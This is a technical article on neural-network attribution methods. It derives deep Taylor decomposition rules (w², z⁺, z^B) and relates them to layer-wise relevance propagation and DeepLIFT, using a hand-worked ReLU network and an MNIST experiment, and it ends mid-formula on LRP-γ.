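# Deep Taylor decomposition and its relation to layer-wise relevance propagation and DeepLIFT

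## Relevance propagation and the conservation rule

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) explains a single output of a trained neural network for a particular input. It takes that output, for instance a score of 5 for the class "horse", and splits it among the input's pixels, working backwards one layer at a time. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced it in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. Deep Taylor decomposition (DTD) is a later attempt to derive LRP's rules from calculus. It approximates each neuron by a linear function and uses that approximation to determine the split. DeepLIFT, from another research group, splits the difference between the network's output and its output for a chosen baseline input.

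Deep Taylor decomposition, layer-wise relevance propagation and DeepLIFT each produce an attribution, which is a score for each input feature that measures how much it contributed to one output of the model. When the input is an image, the scores can be laid out in its shape to form a heatmap. Samek and Müller (2019) describe in *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* how the winning entry in the PASCAL VOC image-recognition competition had learned to recognize horses by a copyright watermark on many of the horse photographs. The organizers and participants missed this for years. Test accuracy could not reveal the problem, because the watermark was in the test photographs too. A heatmap of a single image can reveal it by showing high scores on the watermark.

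Attribution is easy for a linear model f(x) = w1·x1 + … + wd·xd + b. In *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, Samek, Arras and colleagues take the term w_i·x_i as the contribution of feature i. The terms add up to f(x) − b, and a negative term marks a feature that counts against the decision. The weight w_i alone would be a worse measure because it is the same for every input, so it cannot reflect whether the feature was present.

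### What a ReLU network computes

Neural networks are not linear, though ReLU networks come close. In a ReLU network (short for "rectified linear unit") each neuron k multiplies the activations a_j of the layer below by weights w_jk, adds a bias b_k, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise:

a_k = max(0, Σ_j a_j·w_jk + b_k)

The max keeps a stack of such layers from being a single linear function and makes the network piecewise linear. As long as the same neurons stay above zero, the output is a linear function of the input and the gradient stays constant. A connected set of inputs that share one gradient in this way is called a linear region.

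Here is a network small enough to work out by hand. It will serve as the running network for one method after another:

h1 = max(0, x1 − x2),  h2 = max(0, x1 + 2·x2 − 1),  y = 2·h1 + h2

At the input x = (2, 1), the hidden units are h1 = 1 and h2 = 3, and the output is y = 5. We want to know how much of the 5 is due to each input. Both hidden units are above zero here, so we can multiply everything out and get y = 3·x1 − 1. The second input drops out because it lowers h1 and raises h2, and the two effects on y cancel. We can't tell from the arithmetic alone whether x2 contributed nothing or contributed twice in opposite directions, and attribution methods give different answers in cases like this one.

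### First-order Taylor expansion

Calculus offers one way to carry the linear recipe over to nonlinear functions. A first-order Taylor expansion replaces a function by the linear function that has the same value and the same slope at some chosen point x̃:

f(x) ≈ f(x̃) + Σ_i ∂f/∂x_i(x̃)·(x_i − x̃_i)

Each first-order term belongs to one feature, so the terms can serve as an attribution. The approximation leaves out terms of second and higher order, and sometimes only those matter. Samek, Arras and colleagues give the example f(x, y) = x·y, where the two variables only matter jointly. Both first-order terms are zero when this function is expanded at the origin.

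The expansion has no such error inside a linear region. In the running network, x̃ = (1, 0.5) lies in the same region as (2, 1). At x̃ the output is 2 and the gradient is (3, 0), so the expansion gives 2 + 3·(2 − 1) + 0·(1 − 0.5) = 5, which is exact. But it attributes only 3 of the 5 to the features, because the other 2 is f(x̃), which belongs to no feature. Bach and colleagues therefore want x̃ to be a root point, where the output is zero, and to lie close to x.

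For a real image classifier, such points are hard to find. Bach and colleagues note that a search near x can end at an image that looks the same as the original to a person, which makes the expansion uninformative. A search along the line from x to the nearest example of another class tends to pass through images unlike any natural photograph. The gradient is also noisy, which makes explanations built on it noisy. In *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020) fed the image classifier VGG-16 consecutive video frames of an athlete lifting a barbell, and the gradient of the "barbell" score changed much faster than the score did.

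### Dividing the output layer by layer

LRP needs no second point. It works only with the activations that the network computed for the input in question:

1. Run the network forward and record every activation.
2. Give the output neuron a relevance equal to the output. Relevance, written R, is the share of the explained output assigned to a neuron or input feature.
3. Divide the relevance R_k of each neuron among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to a quantity z_jk that measures how much neuron j contributed to neuron k.
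4. At each lower neuron, add up the shares from above. Repeat until the input layer.

In one formula:

R_j = Σ_k (z_jk / Σ_i z_ik)·R_k

The formula does not specify z_jk, and each definition of it gives a different propagation rule. The simplest is LRP-0, which sets z_jk = a_j·w_jk, the amount that neuron j added to neuron k in the forward pass. In tests by Samek, Montavon and colleagues, the whole procedure took only about three times as long as a single forward pass.

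In the running example network, h1 contributes 2·1 = 2 and h2 contributes 1·3 = 3 to the output of 5, so their relevances are 2 and 3. Unit h1 receives 2 from x1 and −1 from x2, for a total of 1, so its relevance of 2 splits into 4 and −2. Unit h2 receives 2 from x1, 2 from x2 and −1 from its bias, for a total of 3, so its relevance of 3 splits into 2, 2 and −1.

| | Share of h1's relevance | Share of h2's relevance | Total |
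|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| x2 | −2 | 2 | 0 |
| bias | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Sum | 2 | 3 | 5 |

LRP-0 thus assigns 6 to x1, 0 to x2 and −1 to the bias. These are the terms of y = 3·x1 − 1, because LRP-0 on a ReLU network is equivalent to multiplying the gradient by the input.

### Conservation and positivity

The bottom row of the table illustrates LRP's central constraint, conservation, which means that the relevances in each layer add up to the output being explained. Bach and colleagues impose it on each neuron, whose relevance must equal both the sum of the shares it receives from above and the sum of the shares it passes to the layer below. Samek, Montavon and colleagues compare this with Kirchhoff's laws for electrical circuits, where the current into a junction equals the current out.

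*Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (2025) puts the condition in matrix form. It treats LRP as a modified gradient, a backward pass that replaces the usual derivatives with other factors, and collects these factors in a matrix. The method conserves relevance if every column sums to 1. For the lower layer of the running network, with a row for the bias, the columns are (2, −1, 0) for h1 and (2/3, 2/3, −1/3) for h2, and both sum to 1.

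Conservation alone does not rule out misleading scores, as Bach and colleagues show with a linear classifier. If the output is divided in proportion to the absolute size of each term, the scores still add up to the output, but every feature gets the same sign as the output, even if its term has the opposite sign. Applied to h1, this rule would give x1 two thirds of the relevance and x2 one third, although x2 lowered h1. Further constraints can exclude such results. Bach and colleagues suggest an ordering constraint, under which an input with a larger positive contribution to a neuron gets at least as large a share of that neuron's relevance. They still define LRP as a set of constraints rather than a single algorithm, so different rules with different results all count as LRP.

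Positivity is a separate property, which requires that no neuron or input feature has negative relevance. LRP-0 does not guarantee it. At the input (0.5, 0.1), the running network has h1 = 0.4, h2 = 0 and y = 0.8, and LRP-0 assigns 1 to x1 and −0.2 to x2. Whether this is a defect depends on what one wants from the scores. Bach and colleagues want negative relevance to mark evidence against the decision, and so do Samek, Arras and colleagues. DTD, by contrast, propagates only positive relevance, as *When Explanations Lie* points out. Positivity is useful because, when the output is positive, relevances that sum to the output and are never negative can be read as percentages of it. Signed relevances can't be read this way because a single feature can exceed 100 percent, as x1 does in the running network with 6 out of 5, or 120 percent.

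### Where the bias goes

The two inputs together have a relevance of 6, while the output is 5. The difference is the −1 on the bias. Bach and colleagues give the general formula for LRP-0. If z_k is the total input to neuron k, bias included, then the relevance that reaches the neurons below is

R_k·(1 − b_k/z_k)

For h2 this is 3·(1 + 1/3) = 4. A positive bias absorbs relevance, and a negative bias adds it. Here the bias lowered h2 by 1, so the inputs have to account for 4 to leave 3.

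There are two common ways to deal with this. Samek, Montavon and colleagues count the bias as an extra input with a constant activation of 1, which gives the table above. Conservation then holds exactly, but only if the sum includes a term that does not correspond to any pixel. The other way, which Bach and colleagues also allow, is to spread the bias's share over the real inputs. Splitting the −1 evenly gives relevances of 5.5 and −0.5, which add up to 5. But the negative score for x2 is misleading, because it counts x2 as evidence against the output even though the output does not depend on x2 in this region.

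Some rules lose relevance by design. The LRP-ε rule adds a small constant ε, with the same sign as the total, to the denominator to keep shares from becoming very large when a neuron's contributions nearly cancel. With ε = 1, a large value chosen for easy arithmetic, only half of h1's relevance would reach x1 and x2. Conservation can therefore be approximate even within the LRP family, so Samek, Arras and colleagues write the conservation equation with an approximate equals sign.

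### The claim that LRP covers other methods

Samek and Müller, two of the inventors of LRP, wrote in 2019 that the generality of the framework "allows also to express other recently proposed explanation techniques". They cite DeepLIFT and Excitation Backprop, which passes a signal down the network as though it were a probability, but they give no derivation. They do not extend the claim to Grad-CAM, which builds coarse heatmaps from a late layer of an image classifier. Their survey lists it separately, among methods that use heuristics to guide the redistribution.

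In their more careful 2020 review, Samek, Montavon and colleagues say that some rules in other propagation techniques overlap with LRP for certain parameter choices. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) groups LRP-ε, DTD and two versions of DeepLIFT in one family, and identifies their essential difference as the recursive rule that carries attributions from one layer to the next. Grouping the methods this way is a weaker claim than saying that one of them contains the others.

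The most recent version reverses the relation by making LRP the special case. In *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework*, Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2026), including Montavon and Müller, start from walks, which are paths through the network with one neuron per layer. They give each walk a positive or negative relevance so that all walks together sum to 1. A neuron's relevance is the sum over the walks that pass through it. With LRP-0 on the running network, and the bias counted as an input, the walks through h1 have relevances 0.8 and −0.4, and the walks through h2 have 0.4, 0.4 and −0.2. Xiong and colleagues say this framework covers any propagation-based method with the conservation property. Existing LRP algorithms fit into it under mild conditions, ignoring constant scale factors.

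The significance of these claims depends on how strictly one defines "LRP". If LRP required only conservation, any scores that add up to the output would qualify, because one could treat the whole network as a single layer. The claims are substantive only if one can write the method as a rule that conserves relevance and is local, meaning that it determines each neuron's shares from quantities at that neuron and its inputs. Even then, they may hold only for networks without biases or only for some kinds of layer.

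If two methods both highlight the watermark on the horse photograph but are the same rule under different names, the second heatmap adds no independent evidence. Conservation also affects how a heatmap can be read, because it lets a reader add up the scores inside the watermark and treat the sum as that region's share of the total. Without conservation, the scores can at most be used to rank the pixels.

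Methods that share a framework can still behave differently. *When Explanations Lie* reports that LRP, DTD and Excitation Backprop all failed a test that replaces a network's learned weights with random ones and checks whether the heatmap changes. DeepLIFT was the only method of this type to pass. If DeepLIFT is a special case of LRP, the behaviour must depend much more on the particular rule than on membership of the family. Users currently have to choose the rule themselves. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026), which applies LRP to models of physical systems, treats the rule for each layer as a design decision that needs a justification. DTD is the best-known attempt to justify the choice of rule.

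## Root points and the rules they give for one layer

Deep Taylor decomposition derives a propagation rule from a choice of root point x̃, where the constant term f(x̃) of the Taylor expansion is zero. Montavon, Bach and colleagues introduced the method in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2015). Several of them had invented LRP, and they conceded that, in practice, people had chosen among its rules mainly by heuristics.

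Montavon and colleagues call a heatmap consistent if it is both conservative and positive. When the output is zero, a consistent heatmap is blank, whereas a merely conservative one could contain positive and negative scores that cancel. But very different heatmaps can be consistent, including one that gives every pixel an equal share of the output and one that gives all of it to the first pixel. In the running network at (2, 1), these are (2.5, 2.5) and (5, 0), and both depend only on the network's output. Montavon and colleagues doubt that anyone could list every property a good heatmap should have, so they rely on a mathematical model, the Taylor expansion, to supply the rest.

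### Expanding the whole network at once

Suppose f measures the evidence for "building" in a photograph of a building among trees. A good root point would be the same photograph with the building blurred and the trees and sky untouched. The difference x − x̃ then contains only the building, and multiplying it by the gradient at x̃ gives each pixel's score. To find such a point, one can look for the nearest root:

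minimize ‖ξ − x‖² subject to f(ξ) = 0, with ξ in the input domain

If f is continuously differentiable and any real-valued input is allowed, the gradient at the nearest root x̃ points in the same direction as x − x̃. Their elementwise products are then nonnegative, so the heatmap is positive.

Searching for a root takes a lot of computation because each small step requires evaluating the network and its gradient again. The search is also non-convex in general, so it can settle on a poor solution and miss the nearest root. Even if it finds a root, the result may not help much, because the root can look the same as the input. Montavon, Lapuschkin and colleagues list this as a further problem in the 2017 journal version, *Explaining nonlinear classification decisions with deep Taylor decomposition*.

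Even if the search finds the nearest root, the first-order Taylor term can miss part of the output. For example, f(x) = max(0, x) + max(0, x − 1) has an output of 3 + 2 = 5 at x = 3, and its nearest root is x̃ = 0. Just above that root, only max(0, x) is active and the slope is 1, so the first-order term is 1·(3 − 0) = 3, which leaves 2 unassigned to any feature. For a smooth function, the missing amount is in the higher-order terms, most of which involve several pixels at once and are hard to divide among them. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so the missing amount comes from the kinks between the root and the input, where the slope changes.

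Samek and colleagues note in their 2020 review that the number of gradient discontinuities in a deep network can grow exponentially with depth in the worst case. They also describe the network's prediction as a sum of local and global effects, for which there may be no single root point that expands linearly to the prediction.

One exception is a ReLU network without biases, which always has a usable root, as Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017) point out in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*. Scaling the input by a positive factor scales the output by the same factor, so one can move from x almost all the way to the origin without leaving the linear region. Each score is then the gradient times the input, and the scores add up to the network's output.

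The running network's bias is small enough that the expansion still works. The root nearest to x is (1/3, 1/3), the corner where both hidden units reach zero. With the gradient (3, 0) of the region that contains x, the expansion assigns 3·(2 − 1/3) = 5 to x1 and 0 to x2.

### Sensitivity analysis

Sensitivity analysis avoids the search by using the gradient at the input itself:

R_i = (∂f/∂x_i)²

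In the running example, the scores are 9 for x1 and 0 for x2. They add up to 9, the squared length of the gradient, rather than to the output of 5. Montavon and colleagues illustrate the difference in their tutorial with a car detector. The squared gradient identifies what would make the image more or less of a car, while a decomposition of the output identifies what makes it a car.

One can still derive sensitivity analysis from a Taylor expansion around a point a tiny step away from x, in the direction in which f falls fastest. With a step of 0.01 times the gradient, the expansion point in the running network is (1.97, 1), where the output is 4.91. The first-order term for x1 is 3·0.03 = 0.09, and the remaining 4.91 is in the constant term. The heatmap is therefore positive but far from conservative, and only the relative sizes of its scores are meaningful.

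### One expansion per neuron

Montavon and colleagues replace the single difficult expansion with many easy ones. They treat each neuron's relevance as a function of the activations in the layer below, find a root of that function, and expand there. In the one-input example, the nearest root is 0 for max(0, x) and 1 for max(0, x − 1). The expansions at these roots give 3 and 2, which add up to the full 5. Each function's only kink is at its nearest root, so no kink lies between that root and the input.

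For a lower neuron i with activation x_i, the first-order terms add up to

R_i = Σ_j ∂R_j/∂x_i (at x̃^(j))·(x_i − x̃_i^(j))

where x̃^(j) is the root chosen for upper neuron j. If every expansion is exact and starts from a root, each layer has the same total relevance as the layer above it. If every term is also zero or more, positivity carries down to the input in the same way. All of this presupposes that R_j is a known function of the activations below. In a deeper network it is usually not known, and a relevance model, which is a simpler function of those activations, has to stand in for it.

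No stand-in is necessary in what Montavon and colleagues call a detection-pooling network, which has one layer of ReLU units and an output that adds them up:

h_j = max(0, Σ_i x_i·w_ij + b_j),  y = Σ_j h_j

Deep Taylor decomposition requires every bias to be zero or negative. This guarantees that the output is zero when all inputs are zero, so at least one root exists. With a positive bias, there may be no root. For example, max(0, x1 + 2·x2 + 1) is never below 1 if the inputs cannot be negative.

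The network in the running example fits this form if we move the output weight of 2 inside the first unit, which becomes max(0, 2·x1 − 2·x2). Multiplying a unit by a positive number does not change where it reaches zero, so the new unit has the same roots as h1.

Relevance passes first through the pooling layer, where the function to expand is y = Σ_j h_j. A root needs hidden activations that add up to zero. ReLU outputs cannot be negative, so they must all be zero. The derivative of y with respect to each h_j is 1, and the expansion gives

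R_j = 1·(h_j − 0) = h_j

Each hidden unit's relevance is its own contribution to the output. In the running network, this is 2 for h1, counting the factor of 2, and 3 for h2, as under LRP-0. The rules differ only in the next step, from the hidden units to the inputs. The function to expand in that step is R_j = max(0, Σ_i x_i·w_ij + b_j), and the expansion needs one of its roots. With two inputs, the roots include every point on the line where the weighted sum plus the bias is zero.

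### A root along a search direction

All the rules come from the same calculation. Start at the input x, choose a direction v, and move backwards along it until the neuron reaches zero. The root has the form x̃ = x − t·v, and the step length t has to satisfy

Σ_i w_ij·(x_i − t·v_i) + b_j = 0

For an active neuron, Σ_i w_ij·x_i + b_j is the relevance R_j, so

t = R_j / Σ_i v_i·w_ij

The slope of R_j with respect to input i is w_ij on the active side of the kink. The first-order term for that input is w_ij·(x_i − x̃_i) = w_ij·t·v_i. Inserting t and summing over the hidden units gives the general rule:

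R_i = Σ_j (v_i·w_ij / Σ_i' v_i'·w_i'j)·R_j

Here v can differ between hidden units. A neuron that is already at zero has no relevance to pass on, because x is itself a root.

This is the LRP formula with v_i·w_ij in place of the unspecified quantity z. In DTD, one neuron's contribution to another is the weight multiplied by the change in the input between the root and x. The length of v cancels, so only its direction matters.

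The fractions for each hidden unit add up to 1, so the rule is conservative for any direction that reaches a root. A direction at right angles to the weights never reaches one, because moving along it doesn't change the neuron's value. The rule is positive if v_i·w_ij is never negative, which means that inputs with positive weights are no higher at the root than at x, and inputs with negative weights are no lower.

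The bias affects the size of R_j and the position of the root, but all of R_j goes to the inputs and none to the bias. LRP-0 with the bias as an extra input assigned −1 to the bias of h2, whereas here the inputs receive exactly 3 from h2.

### The w²-rule for unrestricted inputs

If any real number is a valid input, there is no obstacle to using the nearest root of each neuron. The shortest way to the line where the neuron is zero runs along the weight vector, so v_i = w_ij and the rule becomes

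R_i = Σ_j (w_ij² / Σ_i' w_i'j²)·R_j

Squares are never negative, so the w²-rule is positive as well as conservative.

In the running network, h1 has weights 1 and −1, and its nearest root to the input (2, 1) is (1.5, 1.5). The squared weights are equal, so x1 and x2 each receive half of h1's relevance of 2, or 1. For h2, with weights 1 and 2, the nearest root is (1.4, −0.2). The squared weights are 1 and 4, so x1 receives a fifth of h2's relevance of 3, or 0.6, and x2 receives the remaining 2.4. In total, x1 receives 1.6 and x2 receives 3.4.

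Although x2 lowers h1, it receives positive relevance from h1 because its actual value of 1 lowers h1 less than its root value of 1.5 would. Every DTD rule that gives positive relevance to an input with a negative weight does so by comparing the input's actual value with a higher root value.

The w²-rule divides a neuron's relevance R_j using only the weights, so the input affects the result only through R_j. For example, at the input (2, 0) the hidden units have relevances 4 and 1, and the rule assigns 2 + 0.8 = 2.8 to x2 even though x2 is zero. Montavon and colleagues compare the rule with older measures of variable importance that used absolute weights, and point out that R_j at least makes their version specific to each input.

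### The z⁺-rule for non-negative inputs

The root (1.4, −0.2) is a problem if the inputs cannot be negative. If x1 and x2 were outputs of ReLU units, for example, the expansion would compare x with a point that no input to the network could produce.

The z⁺-rule keeps the root in the non-negative domain by lowering only the inputs that have a positive weight. Its search runs from x to the point where all of those inputs are zero and the others keep their values. At that far end, only negative weights and a bias of at most zero act on the neuron, so it is off, and it must have reached zero somewhere along the way. The direction is v_i = x_i for inputs with a positive weight and 0 for the rest, which gives

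R_i = Σ_j (x_i·w_ij⁺ / Σ_i' x_i'·w_i'j⁺)·R_j

where w⁺ is the weight if it is positive and zero otherwise. No term can be negative, because the inputs are not. The denominator can only be zero if no input contributes positively to the neuron, and then the neuron has no relevance to divide.

For h1, the search keeps x2 at 1 and lowers x1 until the unit reaches zero at (1, 1), so x1 receives all of the relevance, which is 2. For h2, both weights are positive, so the search shrinks both inputs proportionally towards the origin until the unit reaches zero at (0.5, 0.25). Each input contributes 2 to h2, so they split its relevance equally and receive 1.5 each. The totals are 3.5 for x1 and 1.5 for x2.

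Bach and colleagues had already proposed this formula for LRP. Their αβ-rule divides relevance separately among positive and negative contributions, weighted by α and β. For non-negative inputs, the z⁺-rule is the case α = 1, β = 0, and DTD adds a reason for choosing those values.

### The z^B-rule for inputs in a box

Pixel values are usually limited on both sides. Let l_i be the lowest and u_i the highest permitted value of input i, with l_i ≤ 0 ≤ u_i. The z^B-rule searches from x towards the corner of this box that is worst for the neuron, where inputs with a positive weight take their lowest value and inputs with a negative weight take their highest. Every contribution at that corner is zero or negative, so the neuron is off and the search must pass a root. The resulting shares are proportional to

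q_ij = x_i·w_ij − l_i·w_ij⁺ − u_i·w_ij⁻ = (x_i − l_i)·w_ij⁺ + (x_i − u_i)·w_ij⁻

where w⁻ is the negative part of the weight. Both products on the right are zero or more. The first multiplies two factors that are at least zero, and the second multiplies two that are at most zero. Dividing each q_ij by the sum for its neuron makes the rule conservative. The extra terms in the denominator ensure positivity, unlike the stabilizing constant in LRP-ε.

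Suppose both inputs of the running network are limited to [0, 3]. The pre-activation of h1 is lowest at the corner (0, 3). The line from (2, 1) to that corner reaches h1's root at (1.5, 1.5), and each input receives a relevance of 1. For h2 the lowest corner is the origin, so the root is again (0.5, 0.25) and each input receives 1.5. Each input therefore receives 2.5 in total.

| Rule | Permitted inputs | Root for h1 | Root for h2 | x1 | x2 |
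|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w² | any real number | (1.5, 1.5) | (1.4, −0.2) | 1.6 | 3.4 |
| z⁺ | zero or more | (1, 1) | (0.5, 0.25) | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| z^B | between 0 and 3 | (1.5, 1.5) | (0.5, 0.25) | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The z^B result depends on the box. With the same network and input, if the inputs could go up to 9, the root for h1 would be (1.8, 1.8) and the totals would be 1.9 and 3.1. This matters less for images, because the pixel encoding fixes the bounds.

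### What the input domain leaves open

The table gives x2 anything from 30 to 68 percent of the output. Montavon and colleagues select the rule by the domain of the inputs, but Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, object that the domain does not determine a unique root. (They also dispute that the roots are admissible in the first place, since a Taylor expansion of a ReLU network requires a root in the same linear region as the input.)

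The running network supports the objection about uniqueness. Searching straight towards the origin, with v = x, gives the roots (0, 0) for h1 and (0.5, 0.25) for h2, both non-negative. The shares are proportional to x_i·w_ij, as in LRP-0, but without the bias in the denominator. The result is 5.5 for x1 and −0.5 for x2, which is conservative but not positive.

Requiring positivity excludes this direction, but many others remain. For h1, any root from (1, 1) to (2, 2) is non-negative and gives positive scores, and x1 receives anything from 2 down to 0. For h2, the roots from (0, 0.5) to (1, 0) qualify, and x1 receives anything from 2 down to 1. Roots that meet every condition can therefore give x1 any total from 1 to 4 out of 5. The z⁺-rule is a simple choice within this range, but neither the Taylor expansion nor the domain determines it uniquely.

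Later work explicitly treats the root point as a design choice. *Layer-Wise Modality Decomposition for Interpretable Multimodal Sensor Fusion* (2025) identifies two core choices in DTD, the root point and how to divide the bias among the inputs. In the one-layer rules, choosing the root point also determines how the bias is divided. Each input contributes 2 to h2, and the bias takes away 1. The z⁺-rule subtracts half of that from each input's share, while the w²-rule lowers x1's share by 1.4 and raises x2's by 0.4. In *Fast and Accurate Explanations of Distance-Based Classifiers by Uncovering Latent Explanatory Structures* (2025), the user can adjust where each reference point lies on its segment with a parameter between 0 and 1.

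There is a better argument for separate roots than uniqueness, namely that they can make the scores more stable. The tutorial by Montavon and colleagues uses the function max(x1, x2) for non-negative inputs, built from ReLU units as

0.5·max(0, x1 − x2) + 0.5·max(0, x2 − x1) + 0.5·max(0, x1 + x2)

At (2, 1.9), an expansion of the whole function assigns all of the output to the larger input, so the scores are (2, 0). At (1.9, 2), the scores switch to (0, 2), although the output is still 2 and the inputs have barely changed. The z⁺-rule gives (1.05, 0.95) at the first point and (0.95, 1.05) at the second. These scores are nearly even because the unit that adds the two inputs divides its relevance almost evenly between them, and the units that compare them have outputs close to zero.

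### The one-layer MNIST experiment

Montavon and colleagues tested the methods on a network with the same detection-pooling structure. Each image was 28 by 56 pixels and showed two handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset side by side. The network had to detect a digit from 0 to 3 next to a distractor from 4 to 9. It had 400 hidden units and one output, which was trained towards 100 if there was a digit to detect and towards 0 if there was none. Because these targets were fixed, every positive example had roughly the same amount of relevance to distribute. The researchers kept all biases at or below zero throughout training.

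They compared sensitivity analysis, nearest-root Taylor decomposition of the whole function, and DTD with the w²-rule and the z^B-rule. The bounds for the z^B-rule were the limits of the pixel range, −0.5 for black and 1.5 for white. For the nearest-root method, they accepted the closest point at which the output fell below a tenth of its original value. An exact root would have been hard to use in this network because the output is zero only when every hidden unit is off, and the gradient at such points is also zero, except at the kinks.

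All four methods placed most of the relevance on the digit to be detected. Sensitivity analysis produced heatmaps that were strong for some images and weak for others, with considerable relevance at the empty border. The nearest-root heatmaps were selective but incomplete. The w²-rule heatmaps looked similar but were blurred and did not line up perfectly with the digits. The z^B heatmaps were also blurred, but complete and well aligned.

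The two DTD rules probably differed because their formulas treat pixel values differently. The w²-rule divides a neuron's relevance in the same proportions whatever the pixels contain. Under the z^B-rule, a black pixel receives relevance only from hidden units with a negative weight on it, and a fully white pixel only from units with a positive weight on it, so the heatmap follows the strokes more closely.

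Montavon and colleagues tested conservation by plotting the sum of the pixel scores against the network's output for many images. If a method conserves relevance, every point lies on the diagonal. This was true of both DTD rules, but the nearest-root method lost a large fraction of the relevance. Sensitivity analysis is not designed to distribute the output, so its sums are only useful for comparing images. The researchers tested positivity with histograms of the individual pixel scores. The DTD scores were never negative, and the nearest-root scores were mostly positive. The z^B histogram also had a shorter tail than the nearest-root one because the z^B rule spread relevance over more pixels.

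The DTD rules agree with the diagonal as a consequence of the algebra, so the agreement is not independent evidence for them. The loss in the nearest-root method is more informative. The constant term accounts for less than a tenth of the output by construction, so a large loss must come mainly from kinks between the expansion point and the image. A sum of ReLU units can only bend upwards, so an expansion from a low point never overshoots and usually falls short, as in the one-input example.

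It is harder to say whether the heatmaps were good explanations. Montavon and colleagues judged completeness and alignment by eye, and the plots measure only the two properties that the DTD rules satisfy by design. Their supplement also compares DTD with the earlier LRP rules, and the results are more mixed. DTD needed no parameter tuning, while the best LRP parameters changed from one setting to another. For example, α = 2, β = 1 worked well on a large image classifier but produced a lot of negative relevance on MNIST. However, the LRP heatmaps were sharper and tended to put very little evidence on irrelevant parts of the image. Montavon and colleagues did not explain this advantage, leaving it to future work.

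## Extending the rules to deep networks

In a one-layer network, a hidden unit's relevance is its own contribution to the output, so it has an explicit formula to expand, but deeper networks have no such simple formula. An edge detector in an image classifier responds to input from the layers below, but its relevance also depends on how the layers above use the edge, which may belong to a horse or to the fence behind it. Samek, Arras and colleagues point out that the relevance is still a deterministic function of the activations below, because the forward and backward passes are both deterministic. But that function includes the rest of the network and the backward pass down to the neuron, so it is too complex to expand reliably.

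DTD therefore expands a relevance model, a simpler approximation of this function. Montavon and colleagues propose two relevance models that both have the structure of the one-layer network, so the same roots and rules apply.

### The min-max model

The first relevance model is a small network that one trains to predict the relevance R_k of a neuron k:

s_j = max(0, Σ_i a_i·m_ij + e_j),  predicted R_k = Σ_j s_j

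Here a_i are the lower-layer activations and m_ij are learned weights. The bias e_j depends on the relevances R_l in the layer above:

e_j = min(0, Σ_l R_l·n_lj + d_j)

The min keeps the bias at or below zero, as the one-layer rules require. The bias also lets information from the upper layers switch a unit off. In the two-digit MNIST task, for example, the same curved stroke can occur in the digit to be detected or in the distractor, and a unit that responds to it should pass on relevance only in the first case.

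Training the relevance model minimizes the squared difference between the predicted and the true relevance over the data. The w²-, z⁺- or z^B-rule then redistributes the predicted relevance to the lower layer, using the learned weights in place of the network's own. Relevance is conserved only up to the prediction error. The training problem is also non-convex, so two training runs can give different explanations of the same network.

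### The training-free model

Montavon and colleagues did not want to train an extra model for every neuron of a network that had itself taken weeks to train. Their second model needs no training. Suppose the z⁺-rule has already divided the relevance of the layer above, so that neuron k has received

R_k = Σ_l (a_k·w_kl⁺ / Σ_k' a_k'·w_k'l⁺)·R_l

Its activation a_k is a factor in every term, so it can be moved outside the sum:

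R_k = a_k·c_k,  with c_k = Σ_l w_kl⁺·R_l / (Σ_k' a_k'·w_k'l⁺)

The decisive step is to treat c_k as a positive constant. The relevance is then a ReLU neuron with rescaled weights and bias, which Montavon and colleagues call a "relevance neuron" in their tutorial:

R_k = max(0, Σ_j a_j·w_jk·c_k + b_k·c_k)

The rescaling leaves the roots where they were and makes each slope c_k times as large. For a search direction v, the first-order term for input j is therefore

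(v_j·w_jk·c_k / Σ_i v_i·w_ik·c_k)·R_k

and c_k cancels. What remains is the general rule for one layer, so c_k never has to be computed. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2016), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, give the same derivation but put the expansion point slightly on the active side of the root, where the slope of the ReLU is well defined.

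With the z⁺-rule, the relevance of each lower neuron is again its activation times a positive factor:

c_j = Σ_k w_jk⁺·(a_k / Σ_i a_i·w_ik⁺)·c_k

If this factor is also nearly constant, the same argument applies one layer down, and so on to the input. The z⁺-rule has to be used in every layer except the first, where the w²-rule or z^B-rule can be used instead.

The original version of the model also covers pooling layers, which merge several units into one. The relevance of the merged unit has an additional factor, the ratio of the pooled value to the sum of the units' activations. For max-pooling over activations of 3 and 1, this ratio is 3/4. It stays the same if both activations double, but falls to 3/5 if the second rises to 2. Montavon and colleagues also treat this ratio as constant, and divide the relevance in proportion to the activations, here 3 to 1. Bach and colleagues had given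 all of it to the larger unit, which makes the explanation jump when the other unit overtakes it.

### How constant the factor is

In the running example, the hidden units have relevances 2·h1 and 1·h2, so the factors are 2 and 1. These factors are exactly constant because they are the fixed weights of a linear output layer.

This is no longer true one layer further down. Suppose x1 and x2 were outputs of ReLU units in a deeper network. At (2, 1) the z⁺-rule gives them relevances of 3.5 and 1.5, so their factors are 3.5/2 = 1.75 and 1.5/1 = 1.5. If x1 rises by 10 percent, to 2.2, the factors become 1.85 and 1.52. The first changes by about 6 percent because x1 affects both how much relevance h1 and h2 distribute and how large a share x1 gets.

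The tutorial argues that c_j is nearly constant because this dependence weakens in a larger network. The formula for c_j has a sum over all the neurons k that j feeds, and each term contains another sum over all the neurons that feed k. The influence of a_j is therefore "diluted by two nested sums". With hundreds of terms in each sum, changing one activation should have little effect on c_j. However, Montavon and colleagues give no bound on the error, and a root search usually changes many activations at once.

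### LRP-ε, LRP-γ and LRP-αβ

Samek, Arras and colleagues extend the argument to existing LRP rules that lacked a Taylor derivation, and to a newer rule, LRP-γ. In each formula below, the sums over i include the bias as an input with activation 1.

LRP-ε is LRP-0 with the stabilizing constant in the denominator:

R_j = Σ_k (a_j·w_jk / (ε + Σ_i a_i·w_ik))·R_k

LRP-γ increases the positive weights by a factor of 1 + γ, and leaves the negative ones as they are:

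R_j = Σ_k (a_j·(w_jk + γ·w_jk⁺) / Σ_i a_i·(w_ik + γ·w_ik⁺))·R_k

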